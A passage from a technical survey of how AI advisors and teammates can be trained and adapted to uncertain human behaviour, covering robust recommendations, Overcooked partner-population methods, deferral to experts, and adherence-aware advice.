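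The name comes from conformal prediction, a technique for producing sets that contain the next outcome with a chosen probability. Lin and colleagues prove that, with probability at least γ, their set contains costs that would explain the next person's decision, provided that this person comes from the same population as the recorded ones. If the set covers the next decision with certainty, they can also bound how far the recommendation falls short of the best option, both under the true costs (the actual gap) and in the eyes of the person who receives it. The second gap matters because people tend to reject advice that looks bad to them. Both bounds become weaker as the set grows. In the example with 100 units of A, the robust recommendation is to buy B, and the actual gap drops from about 35 to zero.

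They tested the method on simulated data with 1,000 decision makers.

| Problem | Reduction in the actual gap | Reduction in the perceived gap |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 20% to 30% | 15% to 23% |
| Knapsack | 40% to 57% | 14% to 20% |

The ranges cover different values of γ. Most of the improvement came by γ = 50%, after which results stayed level or became slightly worse. With only 160 recorded decisions there was no benefit, because the same data had to be used for both the estimate and the size of the set. A route recommendation took 0.63 seconds to compute instead of 0.01.

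The simulations use the perceived gap as a proxy for acceptance and do not model whether users accept or reject recommendations. Evidence from real drivers may be coming. Mila, an AI research institute, describes a follow-up paper by the same three researchers on recommendations that people are more likely to follow. An abstract in the program of GERAD's *Optimization Days 2026* (2026) describes what appears to be the same method, applied to delivery routes in Toronto. It reports that drivers followed the recommended routes significantly more often than under current industry practice, without a loss in service quality.

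### Robust training for advisors

No published paper appears to use a distributionally robust objective over acceptance models to train a classifier that advises people. The components exist separately, and reweighting a few user types would be a small addition to Bansal and colleagues' training code. They wrote in 2020 that a more rigorous evaluation would need "robust and online estimation of costs and user behavior".

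The closest work is the worst-case version of the adherence model by Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, which guards against a range of adherence levels by planning for the lowest one. Standard methods for robust planning do not apply here because they require the uncertainty in each state to be independent of the others, and a single unknown adherence level links all the states. The problem is still easy to solve because the lowest level is the worst for any advice worth giving. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also solve a version in which a doctor is more likely to follow a recommended dose the closer it is to the usual one, but they assume the probabilities are known.

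Other advisors rely on a single estimate. Wolczynski and colleagues train on an estimated acceptance probability as if it were exact, and Guan and colleagues leave formal robustness guarantees to future work. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou and Wynn, 2026) covers systems that pass difficult cases to an expert whose reliability changes, for instance through fatigue. Its system adapts to the expert's recent results instead of preparing for the worst case. According to the review *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), only 10 of the 50 works it covers model uncertainty about the human side, mostly through coarse traits, self-reports or past reliance.

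Users face a similar problem because they often don't know how good the advisor is. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) examines when a careful person can be sure of benefiting from an AI's forecasts. The person knows how the AI's forecasts relate to their own, which is easy to find out, but not how closely the AI's forecasts follow the truth. They use the AI only if doing so cannot increase their expected error for any forecast quality they consider possible.

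The answer depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Let δ be the lowest covariance between the AI's forecast and the truth that the person considers possible, and γ the highest covariance between the person's errors and the AI's. Let r be the share of the variance in the person's own forecast that is noise. Using the AI is safe exactly when

γ < δr.

Suppose an outcome and an AI's forecast of it each have variance 1, and a person's expected squared error without the AI is 0.5. With δ = 0.5 and r = 0.5, the limit for γ is 0.25. If the errors are unrelated, the person can guarantee an error of at most 0.4375. At γ = 0.15 this guaranteed maximum rises to 0.49, and from γ = 0.25 upward a careful person ignores the AI. Some users who ignore all advice may therefore be acting sensibly on what they know.

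Byun and Wilder found that the errors of people and language models were positively correlated on forecasting and social-science benchmarks, which makes it harder for the models to complement people. Telling the models to focus on factors others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it. Byun and Wilder propose that developers make complementary information an explicit goal when training and evaluating language models.

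## Tests of training against a population of simulated partners

The fullest tests of training an AI for many kinds of people come from cooperative games, in which the AI is a person's teammate rather than their adviser. Most of these experiments use a simplified version of the video game Overcooked that Carroll and colleagues introduced in 2019 to test human-AI teamwork. Two cooks work in a small kitchen, where they put three onions or tomatoes in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, plate it and serve it. Both receive the same reward for each soup. The kitchen layouts require different kinds of coordination. In one, the cooks block each other unless they walk around a ring in the same direction. In another, they stand in separate rooms and neither can make soup alone.

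### What carries over to advice

Developers of such a teammate have the same problem as developers of an advisor, because the AI has to learn before it meets its user, who may be skilled or clumsy and may have different habits from any training partner. The game score also resembles team utility because it depends on what the AI and the person achieve together, but it leaves out the person's effort.

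These experiments also cannot measure overreliance, because players have no recommendations to accept or reject and nothing to verify. A good AI teammate can make up for a weak partner by cooking more soup, whereas an advisor depends on the person to make the decision. Players also see within seconds that the AI is in their way, while a doctor may never learn that a recommendation was wrong.

Simulated partners are also easier to make for a cooking game, because both cooks have the same job and a developer can produce partners by training more copies of the AI. An advisor's user has a different job from the advisor, so simulated users would have to be trained separately. If a developer did this by rewarding good final decisions, fully trained users would accept advice whenever that was worthwhile, and untrained users would accept it more or less at random. Neither would resemble a person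 who has stopped reading the advisor's confidence and accepts everything, so the developer would have to add that type deliberately.

### Fictitious Co-Play

An AI that trains only with copies of itself, a method called self-play, learns conventions that other partners don't share. Two cooks who meet in a corridor can pass on the left or on the right, and an agent that has always passed on the left may get stuck in front of someone who expects the opposite. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, proposed a simple remedy called Fictitious Co-Play:

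1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, changing only the random starting values of their neural networks. They arrive at different conventions.
2. Save three versions of each agent: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained. These stand in for beginners, average players and experts.
3. Freeze all 96 versions and train a new agent with partners drawn at random from them.

Because the partners no longer learn, the new agent has to adapt to them. The earlier versions need no extra training because the developer already produced them while training the final ones.

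Strouse and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which mattered. The table shows the average number of soups delivered per game with partners the agent had not trained with.

| Test partner | Full method | Without earlier versions | Without earlier versions, but with varied network designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model cloned from human play | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Unfamiliar self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
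| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Differences in skill among the training partners helped the agent most. Varying the partners' network designs helped only when their earlier versions were left out of the population. A larger population also helped, but gains were small beyond 32 self-play agents. Paired with the cloned human model, the agent delivered 8.4 soups after training with 4 self-play agents and their earlier versions, 9.1 with 8, and 10.6 with 32.

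The main baseline was an agent trained with a single model of a person. The researchers recorded five games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens and trained networks to imitate the players, a method called behavioral cloning. A network trained on half of the recordings was the baseline's training partner, and one trained on the other half was the simulated person in the table above. Fictitious Co-Play did better with this simulated person than the baseline did, even though only the baseline had trained with a model of that kind.

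The result held when the agents played with people. Each of 114 participants in the United States played 20 one-minute games with a random sequence of agents and earned a bonus for every soup. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with the cloned-model agent, a self-play agent, or an agent from a population that had trained together (p < 0.001 for each). Participants also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to each of the others, although the preference over the cloned-model agent was barely significant (p = 0.047).

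The players' movements suggest why. In kitchens with two pots, people used both about equally, and so did the Fictitious Co-Play agent, while the other agents strongly favored one. An agent that relies on one pot for every soup will wait beside it while the person fills the other.

This experiment is good evidence that training with varied partners can work better than training with one model of a person, but that model was built from little data. Strouse and colleagues also note that their method needs a known and fixed reward. If people's aims in a task differ from that reward, partners trained on it may be poor stand-ins for them.

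### Varied and difficult partners

Relying on random starting values to produce variety is wasteful, since many of the agents may end up playing alike. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, reward variety directly. While training the partners, they add a bonus to the task reward for each action a in state s:

bonus = −α · log π̄(a | s),

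where π̄ is the average of all the partners' action probabilities and α sets the weight of the bonus. A partner therefore gains by doing things that the population as a whole rarely does.

The bonus does not distinguish between partners who differ from each other and partners who each act at random. Suppose two partners reach a fork. If both always go left, the average bonus is zero. It is 0.69α if one always goes left and the other always goes right, but also if both choose at random each time. The population may thus include partners with different habits, which is the aim, and partners without any habits. Zhao and colleagues describe some of each in their recordings, including a cook who drops an onion in a random spot.

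They also changed how often the new agent meets each partner. If it meets all of them equally often, it can raise its average score by doing well with easy partners and neglecting difficult ones. They therefore rank the partners by the score the agent currently achieves with them and set the probability of meeting a partner in proportion to

rank^β, with β = 3,

where the partner with the lowest score has the highest rank. With 5 agents saved at three stages, there are 15 partners. The hardest then appears in 23% of games, the three hardest together in 58%, and the easiest almost never. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a smooth approximation of the worst-case objective.

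It also shares that objective's weakness with hopeless partners, because training may concentrate on untrained cooks who produce few soups with any teammate.

Zhao and colleagues prove a guarantee for people who resemble someone in the population. Suppose that, in every situation, a person's probability of each action differs from that of one of the partners by less than a fraction ε. If C is the agent's lowest expected score with any partner and a game has T steps, the agent's expected score with the person is more than

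C · (1 − ε)^T.

The guarantee weakens quickly as games get longer. For a game of 400 steps, it is 67% of C when ε = 0.1% and less than 2% of C when ε = 1%. No real player will match a simulated cook that closely, so the evidence for the method has to come from experiments.

In a test with players recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the agent scored higher on average over five kitchens than Fictitious Co-Play and three other methods, and about as high as two people playing together. But the paper does not state how many people took part, and for two of the other methods it reuses results from the 2019 experiment by Carroll and colleagues. In simulated tests, the researchers gave Fictitious Co-Play only 10 self-play agents, although Strouse and colleagues had found that adding agents improved results up to about 32.

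### Partners from a generative model

A list of partners leaves gaps between the behaviors it includes, however varied it is. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) fills these gaps with a generative model that learns from recorded games and can then produce new players. The model compresses each player's behavior in a game into 16 numbers and learns to predict the player's actions from them. Drawing 16 new numbers at random produces a new partner, which may blend the habits of several recorded players. The agent plays with a different partner in every training game.

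The recordings can come from simulated players, people, or both. For the mixed version, the researchers train the generative model on 100,000 simulated games and then adjust it with a small number of human games. They average each of the 16 numbers across the human games and draw new partners around that point, to concentrate on the part of the range where human play falls.

They tested nine agents with 80 people in two difficult kitchens. Counter Circuit allows several strategies, such as passing ingredients over a counter or carrying them around it. Multi-strategy Counter adds a choice between onion soup and tomato soup, and a wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. The table shows average scores, with standard errors between 1 and 3 points.

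| Training partners | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play population | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| The same, with generated partners | 57.9 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi population | 56.9 | 27.1 |
| The same, with generated partners | 72.2 | 34.7 |
| Maximum-entropy population | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| The same, with generated partners | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| One model cloned from human games | 53.5 | 85.3 |
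| Human games, with generated partners | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| Maximum-entropy population and human games, with generated partners | 91.1 | 93.1 |

Generated partners gave better results than the plain simulated population in all six comparisons, and the difference was significant in all but one, the maximum-entropy population in Counter Circuit. When the generative model was trained only on human games, it helped in one kitchen and made no significant difference in the other.

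The ranking in the table is also the opposite of the one Strouse and colleagues found. Here the agent trained with one cloned model scored at least twice as high as Fictitious Co-Play. This may be partly because Liang and colleagues used 8 self-play agents for Fictitious Co-Play instead of 32. But in the earlier experiment, cutting the population to 8 reduced deliveries with a simulated person by only 14%, which is too little to explain a halved score. The two groups also used different learning algorithms, and Strouse and colleagues trained their agents for ten times as many steps. A ranking of methods can evidently depend on how well each group implements them.

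CoMeDi looks for simulated partners that play well with themselves but poorly with one another. Its partners never learned to cook with tomatoes, a strategy that people use, because a tomato cook and an onion cook can ruin each other's soup beyond repair and the method avoids such pairs. The generative model learned from these partners and never used tomatoes either. It can blend their habits but cannot add a strategy that none of them uses, so the score with people stayed near 35.

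### Adversarial partners without sabotage

An agent trained with randomly drawn partners spends much of its training with partners it already works well with. An adversary, a second network that searches for the partners who cause the agent the most trouble, would make better use of that training time. This approach comes closest to the robust objectives described earlier, but it fits cooperative games poorly because the most troublesome teammate is one who doesn't cooperate.

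Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, deal with two forms of this problem. An adversary that minimizes the team's score can choose a partner who stands still. Rewarding it for regret instead removes that temptation. They define regret as

(score of the partner with a copy of itself) − (score of the partner with the agent).

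A partner that never moves scores nothing with a copy of itself, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing one. But regret alone does not exclude a partner that tests for a secret signal, cooperates with copies of itself that give the signal, and sabotages everyone else. To prevent this, the researchers let the adversary choose only the 16 numbers that go into a frozen generative model like that of Liang and colleagues. The model was trained on cooperative games, so the adversary can select from the partners it generates but cannot train them to sabotage.

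The following made-up scores show how the two measures work together.

| Partner | Score with a copy of itself | Score with the agent | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 0 | 20 | −20 |
| Prefers tomato soup | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Sabotages unless it gets a signal | 100 | 0 | 100 |

An adversary that minimizes the score would choose the saboteur or, if the frozen model rules it out, the partner who stands still. An adversary that maximizes regret with the frozen model chooses the tomato cook, the only one of the three worth training for. In experiments, an adversary that used the frozen model but not regret settled on one region of partners with low scores, including one who stood in a corner. When it maximized regret, it moved from region to region as the agent learned to handle each kind of partner.

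This formula replaces the best possible score, used in the earlier definition of regret, with the partner's score when paired with a copy of itself. That is a poor substitute when the partner is weak. Two beginners may serve no soups together, although a strong teammate could serve several with either of them. The formula then gives a regret of zero or less, however much better the agent could do, so the adversary is not rewarded for choosing beginners. This could matter with real users, since about half the participants in the experiment by Liang and colleagues called themselves novices at Overcooked.

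Chaudhary and colleagues compared their agent with five others in a study with 40 people, each of whom played one round with every agent. In Multi-strategy Counter, their agent beat all five and scored 38% higher than the previous best method, the maximum-entropy population with generated partners. In Counter Circuit, its score did not differ significantly from that method's or the plain maximum-entropy population's, which the researchers attribute to scores already being close to the maximum.

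The reported certainty is too high. One of the p-values is about 10⁻¹⁸⁰, which is hardly possible with 40 people and one score each, so the test probably treated many measurements from the same person as independent. The 38% gain is large enough to take seriously, but it comes from a small group of players in one kitchen.

### Partners that pull in different directions

Training with a population can raise the average score while making the agent worse with some partners. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call this cooperative incompatibility in *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*. In an example they take from earlier research, a Fictitious Co-Play agent settles on making onion soup. It does well with people who like onion soup, but its onions get in the way of a player who is making tomato soup.

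To detect the problem, Li and colleagues identified the teammate with whom each member of the population scores highest, excluding itself. If training works for everybody, the newest agent is the best teammate for all the others. When they applied this check to maximum-entropy training, the average reward kept rising, but after a while many members scored highest with older agents. An average can rise even when results with some partners get worse. For example, if an agent scores 60 with each of four partners, and further training changes the scores to 100, 100, 100 and 10, the average rises from 60 to 77.5 although the agent does much worse with the fourth partner.

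Their own method adds new agents to the population one at a time. It trains each new agent mostly with the members that cooperate worst with the others, and partly with itself so that it also plays well with experts. The new agent only has to rank among the most preferred teammates, because they consider it hard or even impossible to produce one that every member prefers. In a study with 130 people, who played with two agents in each of five kitchens, participants preferred the resulting agent on measures such as teamwork and fluency. These ratings don't measure whether teams scored higher with it.

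Whether one agent can serve two partners who need different plans depends on what it can observe. No fixed plan suits both the onion cook and the tomato cook, but an agent that watches which ingredient the person picks up first can serve either. An advisor often has less information, because it may have to give its recommendation before the user has done anything. In the earlier comparison, users who accept every recommendation needed advisor S and threshold followers needed advisor T, but a system that sees only the case cannot tell which kind of user it has.

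Theory supports the view that some observation of partners is unavoidable. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations of Socially Rational Agents*, analyze repeated games in which the players do not know each other's payoffs. They prove that even if every member of a population learns rationally and any two members cooperate well, a newcomer may still be unable to cooperate with them. In the corridor example, groups that always pass on the left and groups that always pass on the right are both rational and cooperate perfectly, but a newcomer cannot deduce which kind it has joined. The paper also shows that a newcomer who first watches members interact may need far fewer observations than it would need to imitate them.

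Advice also depends on conventions. "Fairly sure" may mean 60% in one hospital and 90% in another, and an advisor can't tell which by reasoning about how rational doctors would behave.

### Deferring to an expert the system has not met

*Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) applies the population idea to a setting closer to advice. An ordinary deferral system learns when to hand a case to one particular expert, so it may hand over the wrong cases when a different expert is on duty. The new system trains with many experts. It learns to use a few of each expert's past decisions to choose which other cases to defer to that expert, and it can adapt to an unfamiliar expert from a similar number of decisions.

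Seeing a few cases from each doctor could make a system more accurate. Suppose a model recognizes a certain skin cancer 80% of the time, while half of all doctors recognize it 95% of the time and the other half 60%. The average doctor is right 77.5% of the time, so a system that uses only the average never defers and is right 80% of the time. With perfect knowledge of each doctor's accuracy, it would defer only to the better half and be right 87.5% of the time.

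Suppose the system also has five past cases for the doctor on duty. If the doctor got all five right, there is a 91% chance that they belong to the better half, and the system should defer to them. If the doctor missed even one, the chance is 44% or less, and the model should decide. This rule gives an average accuracy of 85.0%, which achieves two thirds of the possible gain. Accuracy with weaker doctors falls from 80% to 78.4%, because the system defers to those who happen to get all five right.

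The example assumes that somebody knows the correct answers to the five cases. An advisor would also have to learn when the doctor accepts a recommendation, and five cases may include no disagreements to learn this from.

### Broad coverage or an accurate model

The studies disagree on whether a varied population without human data works better with real people than one model cloned from human play.

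| Study | Result with people |
|---|---|
| Strouse and colleagues, five kitchens | Population better |
| Liang and colleagues, Counter Circuit | Best plain population better, 76 to 54 |
| Liang and colleagues, Multi-strategy Counter | Cloned model better, 85 to 64 |
| Chaudhary and colleagues, both kitchens | Adversarial training better |

Training with the cloned model led to higher scores than training with the self-play population in Multi-strategy Counter, where players can choose between two soups. Self-play partners may never explore that choice, but a few dozen human games were enough to include both soups. The population did better in Counter Circuit, where the recipe is fixed and players differ mainly in their routes and skill. In Multi-strategy Counter, the harder kitchen, training with generated partners led to a score of 88, against 85 for the cloned model, a difference within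 the margin of error.

In experiments with people, Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024) found no significant difference in performance between agents trained with a population and an agent built on a model of human behavior. A third kind of agent, which modeled what people believe the AI intends to do and took those beliefs into account when choosing its actions, did better than all of them.

This finding suggests that both approaches leave out how a person's behavior depends on what they think the AI will do. A clone of recorded games shows how people behaved with the partners they had at the time, and a population contains many fixed ways of behaving. But a person who thinks the AI is about to fetch a plate will go for an onion instead. An accurate model of that response helped more than an accurate record of past behavior or a wider range of partners.

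In most of these tests, a varied population of partners mattered more than the accuracy of a single cloned model, but only when the population included the differences that people actually showed. For Fictitious Co-Play, variation in partners' skill mattered more than variation in their network designs. CoMeDi failed because its partners lacked the tomato strategy, even though they varied in other ways. Human data can help find such gaps. Adding a small number of human games to the generated maximum-entropy partners raised the score from 81 to 91 in Counter Circuit. The score also rose from 88 to 93 in Multi-strategy Counter, but that difference could be chance.

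The equivalent for an advisor would be to simulate many kinds of user and use a few dozen recorded sessions to choose which kinds to train with most. Those sessions would have to include low-confidence advice, as in the choice between S and T.

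## Learning the user's behavior during use, and designs that assume less about it

Robust objectives and simulated populations shape an advisor before anyone uses it. An advisor can instead start with an initial model of the user and update it as the user responds. Other designs assume less about the user. They combine specialized advisors, measure people's results without explaining the behavior behind them, or let either the person or the AI decide each case alone.

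### Starting from full adherence

Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, extend the adherence model of Grand-Clément and Pauphilet to an AI that doesn't know the adherence level. A person makes H decisions in a row, such as the steps of one treatment, and this sequence is one episode. At each step the AI recommends an action or stays silent. Adherence can differ for every pairing of situation and recommendation. In the simpler version, the developer knows how the environment works and what the person does without advice. The algorithm has four steps:

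1. Assume that the person follows every recommendation.
2. Calculate the best advice under the current estimate.
3. Give this advice for one episode and record which recommendations the person follows.
4. Set the estimate to the highest adherence level that is still plausible given the record, and return to step 2.

The optimism is meant to let the AI correct its estimate of adherence through use. As in the model of Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, the best achievable result never falls as adherence rises, so an estimate that is too high makes advice look more useful than it is. The AI then tries the advice, and the person's refusals correct the estimate. An estimate that is too low can last forever, because the AI stops making the recommendation and never sees anyone follow it.

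Chen and colleagues prove a limit on how long the learning takes. With high probability, the number of episodes in which the advice falls short of the best by more than ε is at most of the order

H²S²A/ε²,

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. A comparable general-purpose algorithm has H³ in place of H². Take 10 decisions per episode, 5 states, 2 actions and at most 1 point per decision. For a shortfall of 1 point out of 10, the formula gives 5,000 episodes, and the general-purpose one gives 50,000. If the developer knows neither the environment nor the person's habits, the formula for a second algorithm by Chen and colleagues, H⁵SA/ε², gives a million. These figures ignore constants and cover the least favorable problem, so learning may be much faster in practice. Chen and colleagues conclude that knowing the environment and the person's habits in advance greatly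 reduces the number of episodes needed.

### Telling acceptance from coincidence

Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos (2023), in *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations*, let the algorithm learn the environment as well. They use Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, and track the share θ of recommendations that the person has followed. This share replaces the known adherence level in Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's formula. Faros and colleagues prove that these estimates converge to the correct values, but the proof gives no upper bound on how long this takes.

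They assume that the developer knows the person's habit and that this habit always leads to the same action in the same state. Otherwise the algorithm could not recognize a refusal. Suppose a person follows half of all recommendations and otherwise picks one of two actions at random. This person takes the recommended action 75% of the time, so counting those actions as adherence overstates it by 25 percentage points.

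Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, avoid this by estimating acceptance and fallback behavior together. They start with a belief about both, in the form of probabilities for different kinds of user. At each step, their assistant

1. draws several possible users from the belief and finds the best advice for each;
2. suggests an action by sampling from this set of advice;
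3. sees what the person does and updates the belief by Bayes' rule.

If the person accepts the assistant's suggestion with probability α, the probability that they take a given action is (1 − α) times its probability under their own policy, plus α if the assistant suggested that action.

Suppose α is either 90% or 30%, and the person otherwise picks one of two actions at random. The person's action then matches the suggestion with probability 95% at the higher level and 65% at the lower, and departs from it with probability 5% or 35%. One departure therefore favors the lower level by 7 to 1, while one match favors the higher level by about 1.5 to 1. Three matches and two departures together favor the lower level by about 16 to 1.

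An assistant that keeps repeating the same suggestion may not learn whether a user follows its advice. Someone who ignores all advice but habitually chooses the suggested action 75% of the time produces the same record as someone who follows half of the advice. The assistant can tell them apart only by sometimes suggesting the other action.

Like Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, Dieckow and Murena show that recommending the best actions can leave people worse off than giving them no advice. In their example, such advice helps only if α is above one half.

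Dieckow and Murena tested their method in a simulated grid in which landmarks attract or repel the user. When the user accepted suggestions with a probability of up to 30%, the method clearly outperformed suggesting the best actions and matched an assistant that knew the user's true parameters. With a user who moved at random, which the model did not account for, it did about as well as suggesting the best actions. When acceptance declined over time and the assistant could stay silent, it saved its suggestions for the states that mattered most. They did not test the method with human users, and the assistant may need to train new policies at each step, which takes a lot of computation.

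In a separate test, they gave the assistant wrong parameters. Performance fell most when the assistant greatly overestimated acceptance, which is the error that Chen and colleagues' algorithm starts with.

### What the first users lose

If the AI starts optimistically in the earlier five-state example with γ = 0.99, a person who follows 90% of the standard advice earns 17.6 points less than the 98.0 that their habits alone would earn. A cautious start can prevent the AI from learning about adherence, because if the worst-case advice is to keep the habit, the person behaves the same whether or not they listen.

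Learning a user's behavior takes fewer cases if the choice is between a few already trained advisors. Suppose the developer gives every user advisor T and switches anyone who accepts one of its low-confidence recommendations unchecked to advisor S. Threshold followers never do this, so they lose nothing. Users who accept everything lose 0.12 per case until the switch, which comes after two cases on average, so they lose 0.24 in total on average. If everyone gets S from the start, threshold followers lose 0.03 per case. Beyond eight cases, their total loss exceeds 0.24, and the learning scheme has the smaller worst-case loss.

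This assumes that the system can detect whether a user checked the case, for example because they opened the patient's file. If it records only final decisions, it can't distinguish a threshold follower from a user who accepts everything in cases where T is right, which are 60% of low-confidence cases. The probability that a threshold follower never departs from T's recommendation in six low-confidence cases is about 5%. Waiting for six takes 12 cases on average, so a user who accepts everything loses 1.44, and learning gives a net benefit only after 48 cases.

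Less extreme users are harder to classify, but misclassifying them does little harm. Someone who accepts 30% of T's low-confidence advice unchecked loses 0.015 per case. A developer needs about 25 low-confidence cases to distinguish this person from one who accepts 10% and be right roughly nine times in ten.

A person who consults a symptom checker once will not reach any of these numbers. The developer can still learn about users as a group, but then early users bear losses that benefit later ones. Data from earlier users can provide a better starting estimate, as in the deferral system that adapts to an unfamiliar expert from a few past decisions. The developer can also give the advisor less to learn. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* describes a system that only has to learn which form of support, such as a model's output or advice from a senior colleague, suits each person.

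### Users who change

A running share of recommendations followed gives every past decision equal weight, so it reacts slowly. If a user followed 90% of 1,000 recommendations and then begins to follow only half, the estimate is still 86% after another 100. An estimate based only on recent decisions reacts faster but is noisier. If adherence is near 70% and drifts by 10 percentage points every 100 cases, the most accurate simple average uses about the last 75 cases and still has a typical error of 6.5 percentage points.

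Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick study how a model should defer cases to an expert whose reliability changes over time. They cite a workshop study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly recognized, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Their system hands a case to the expert when the expert's probability of being right at that moment is at least as high as the model's, whereas an ordinary deferral system uses the expert's average reliability all day.

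It estimates this probability with a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier inputs. The network learns from training data how accuracy usually changes over a session. During use, it also receives the expert's most recent verified result, which exists only for cases handed over to the expert.

Mou and colleagues built simulated experts from the accuracy curves of three people who had labeled photographs, and trained the system on each curve. The table shows the percentage of photographs that the expert and the model together labeled correctly.

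| Deferral system | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.4 | 91.5 | 93.9 |
| Adapts to time and feedback | 93.7 | 93.7 | 94.8 |
| Adapts to time only | 93.3 | 93.6 | 94.8 |

Most of the gain came from the pattern the system had learned before use. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from that pattern, adding about 0.6 points for the first person in a simulated temporary drop of 15 percentage points. The system also did better when Mou and colleagues replayed the three people's actual answers, with gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the smallest gain could be due to chance with only 200 answers per person.

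They report similar gains for chest X-rays and hate speech, but with simulated experts whose accuracy depended only on time. For the X-rays, they exaggerated the radiologist's fatigue so that the methods would differ clearly. They point out that a system that rarely defers cannot detect when an expert has recovered, and suggest deferring occasionally to find out. Unlike such a system, an advisor can observe after every case whether the final decision matches its recommendation, but it still learns whether the decision was right only if someone verifies the outcome.

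### Two specialized advisors

Amin and colleagues argue that a single advisor trained for team performance can undermine itself by giving up accuracy on cases where people are confident. It then contradicts them on those cases, and they stop trusting it on the cases where they need it. In their acceptance model, the probability that people take advice on difficult cases equals the rate at which the advisor agrees with them on confident ones.

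If people are right on half of the difficult cases, an advisor that is right on 80% of them but agrees with confident users only 60% of the time raises their accuracy to 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68%. If it agreed 90% of the time, their accuracy would be 77%.

Amin and colleagues therefore train two models. One, the aligned model, learns to predict what people decide where they are confident, and the other learns the right answers where people are unsure. For each case, the system shows the recommendation of whichever model is more confident in its own prediction, so it needs no measure of the user's confidence. They prove that if both models' confidence is accurate to within ε, team accuracy is at most ε below that of a system that is told which cases the user feels confident about. The proof also requires the aligned model to be the more confident of the two wherever people are confident.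 If it is also the more confident model in a case where people are unsure, its recommendation must be nearly as accurate as the other model's.

They tested the pair on the photographs of objects and dogs from the experiment by Mahmood and colleagues. They simulated users from recorded human answers, using agreement between labelers as a proxy for confidence. People alone were right 65.1% of the time.

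| Advisor | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the team |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-trained | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Aligned model only | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Complementary model only | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Single team-trained model | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Pair, chosen by confidence | 82.6% | 75.1% |

Amin and colleagues report relative gains of up to 9% (6.0 percentage points) over the accuracy-trained advisor and 6% (4.2 points) over the team-trained one.

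The comparison favors the pair, because Amin and colleagues stopped training each model at about human accuracy to leave people something to contribute. Together, the two models are right on 82.6% of the photographs, far above human accuracy. So part of the gain comes from a much more accurate AI, and a single model with more training might have achieved some of it. The pair is also 7.5 points more accurate alone than with the simulated users.

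The simulated users follow the acceptance model that motivated the design. That model assumes confident people never change their minds, so agreeing with their mistakes does no harm in the simulation. With real people, an advisor trained to imitate them could confirm mistakes that honest disagreement might have corrected. The agreement also makes users accept more advice on difficult cases, whether or not that advice is good. If the complementary model were right on only 40% of the difficult cases in the example above, raising agreement from 60% to 90% would lower the user's accuracy from 44% to 41%.

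### Measuring results instead of modeling behavior

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) measure how often people are right when they see a given AI prediction, rather than modeling how people use advice. This "sufficient statistic" is enough for a developer to choose between showing the prediction and automating the decision, without knowing why people respond as they do.

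For example, suppose people make the right decision 91% of the time when they see a prediction with 95% confidence, and 72% of the time when they see one with 60% confidence. If the stated confidence is accurate, the developer should automate the cases with 95% confidence and leave the others to people. The calculation is the same whether people fall short of 95% because of distrust, overconfidence or inattention.

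In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that people responded too little to the AI's predictions and made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and left the rest to people, who saw the AI's predictions. Automation was valuable, but showing people the predictions added almost nothing.

The measurements remain valid only while people respond to a given prediction as they did in the experiment. If the developer retrains the AI, it will assign 60% confidence to different cases, and people may do better or worse on them. The approach is therefore better suited to deciding how to use a finished model than to training one, because training requires predicting how people will perform with advisors nobody has tried. The same is true of the trial that Wolczynski and colleagues use before deployment to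 withdraw harmful advisors.

### Letting either the person or the AI decide

A developer can also avoid modeling whether people accept advice by building a system that gives them none. Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and De-Arteaga (2023), in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, train a decision policy together with a router that sends each case either to the policy or to a person, who does not see the AI's choice.

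Gao and colleagues study decisions such as which interest rate to offer a borrower, where the records include the outcome only for the rate someone chose. A common remedy is to weight each outcome by one divided by the probability of that choice, so that rare choices count as much as frequent ones. This requires a model of how people made past decisions, but not of how they respond to advice. Gao and colleagues note that if people always made the same choice, the data cannot show what an alternative would have earned. In one version of their method, they treat such consistency as a sign of expertise.

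In the 2025 revision, Gao and colleagues describe their method as robust to errors in both the behavior model and the reward model, which predicts the outcome of each action. Statisticians often achieve such robustness with a doubly robust estimator, which starts from the reward model's prediction and corrects it using the model's weighted errors on recorded cases.

Suppose loan officers offered a low rate to 20% of borrowers, and it earned 10 on average. The estimate of its value depends on which model is wrong:

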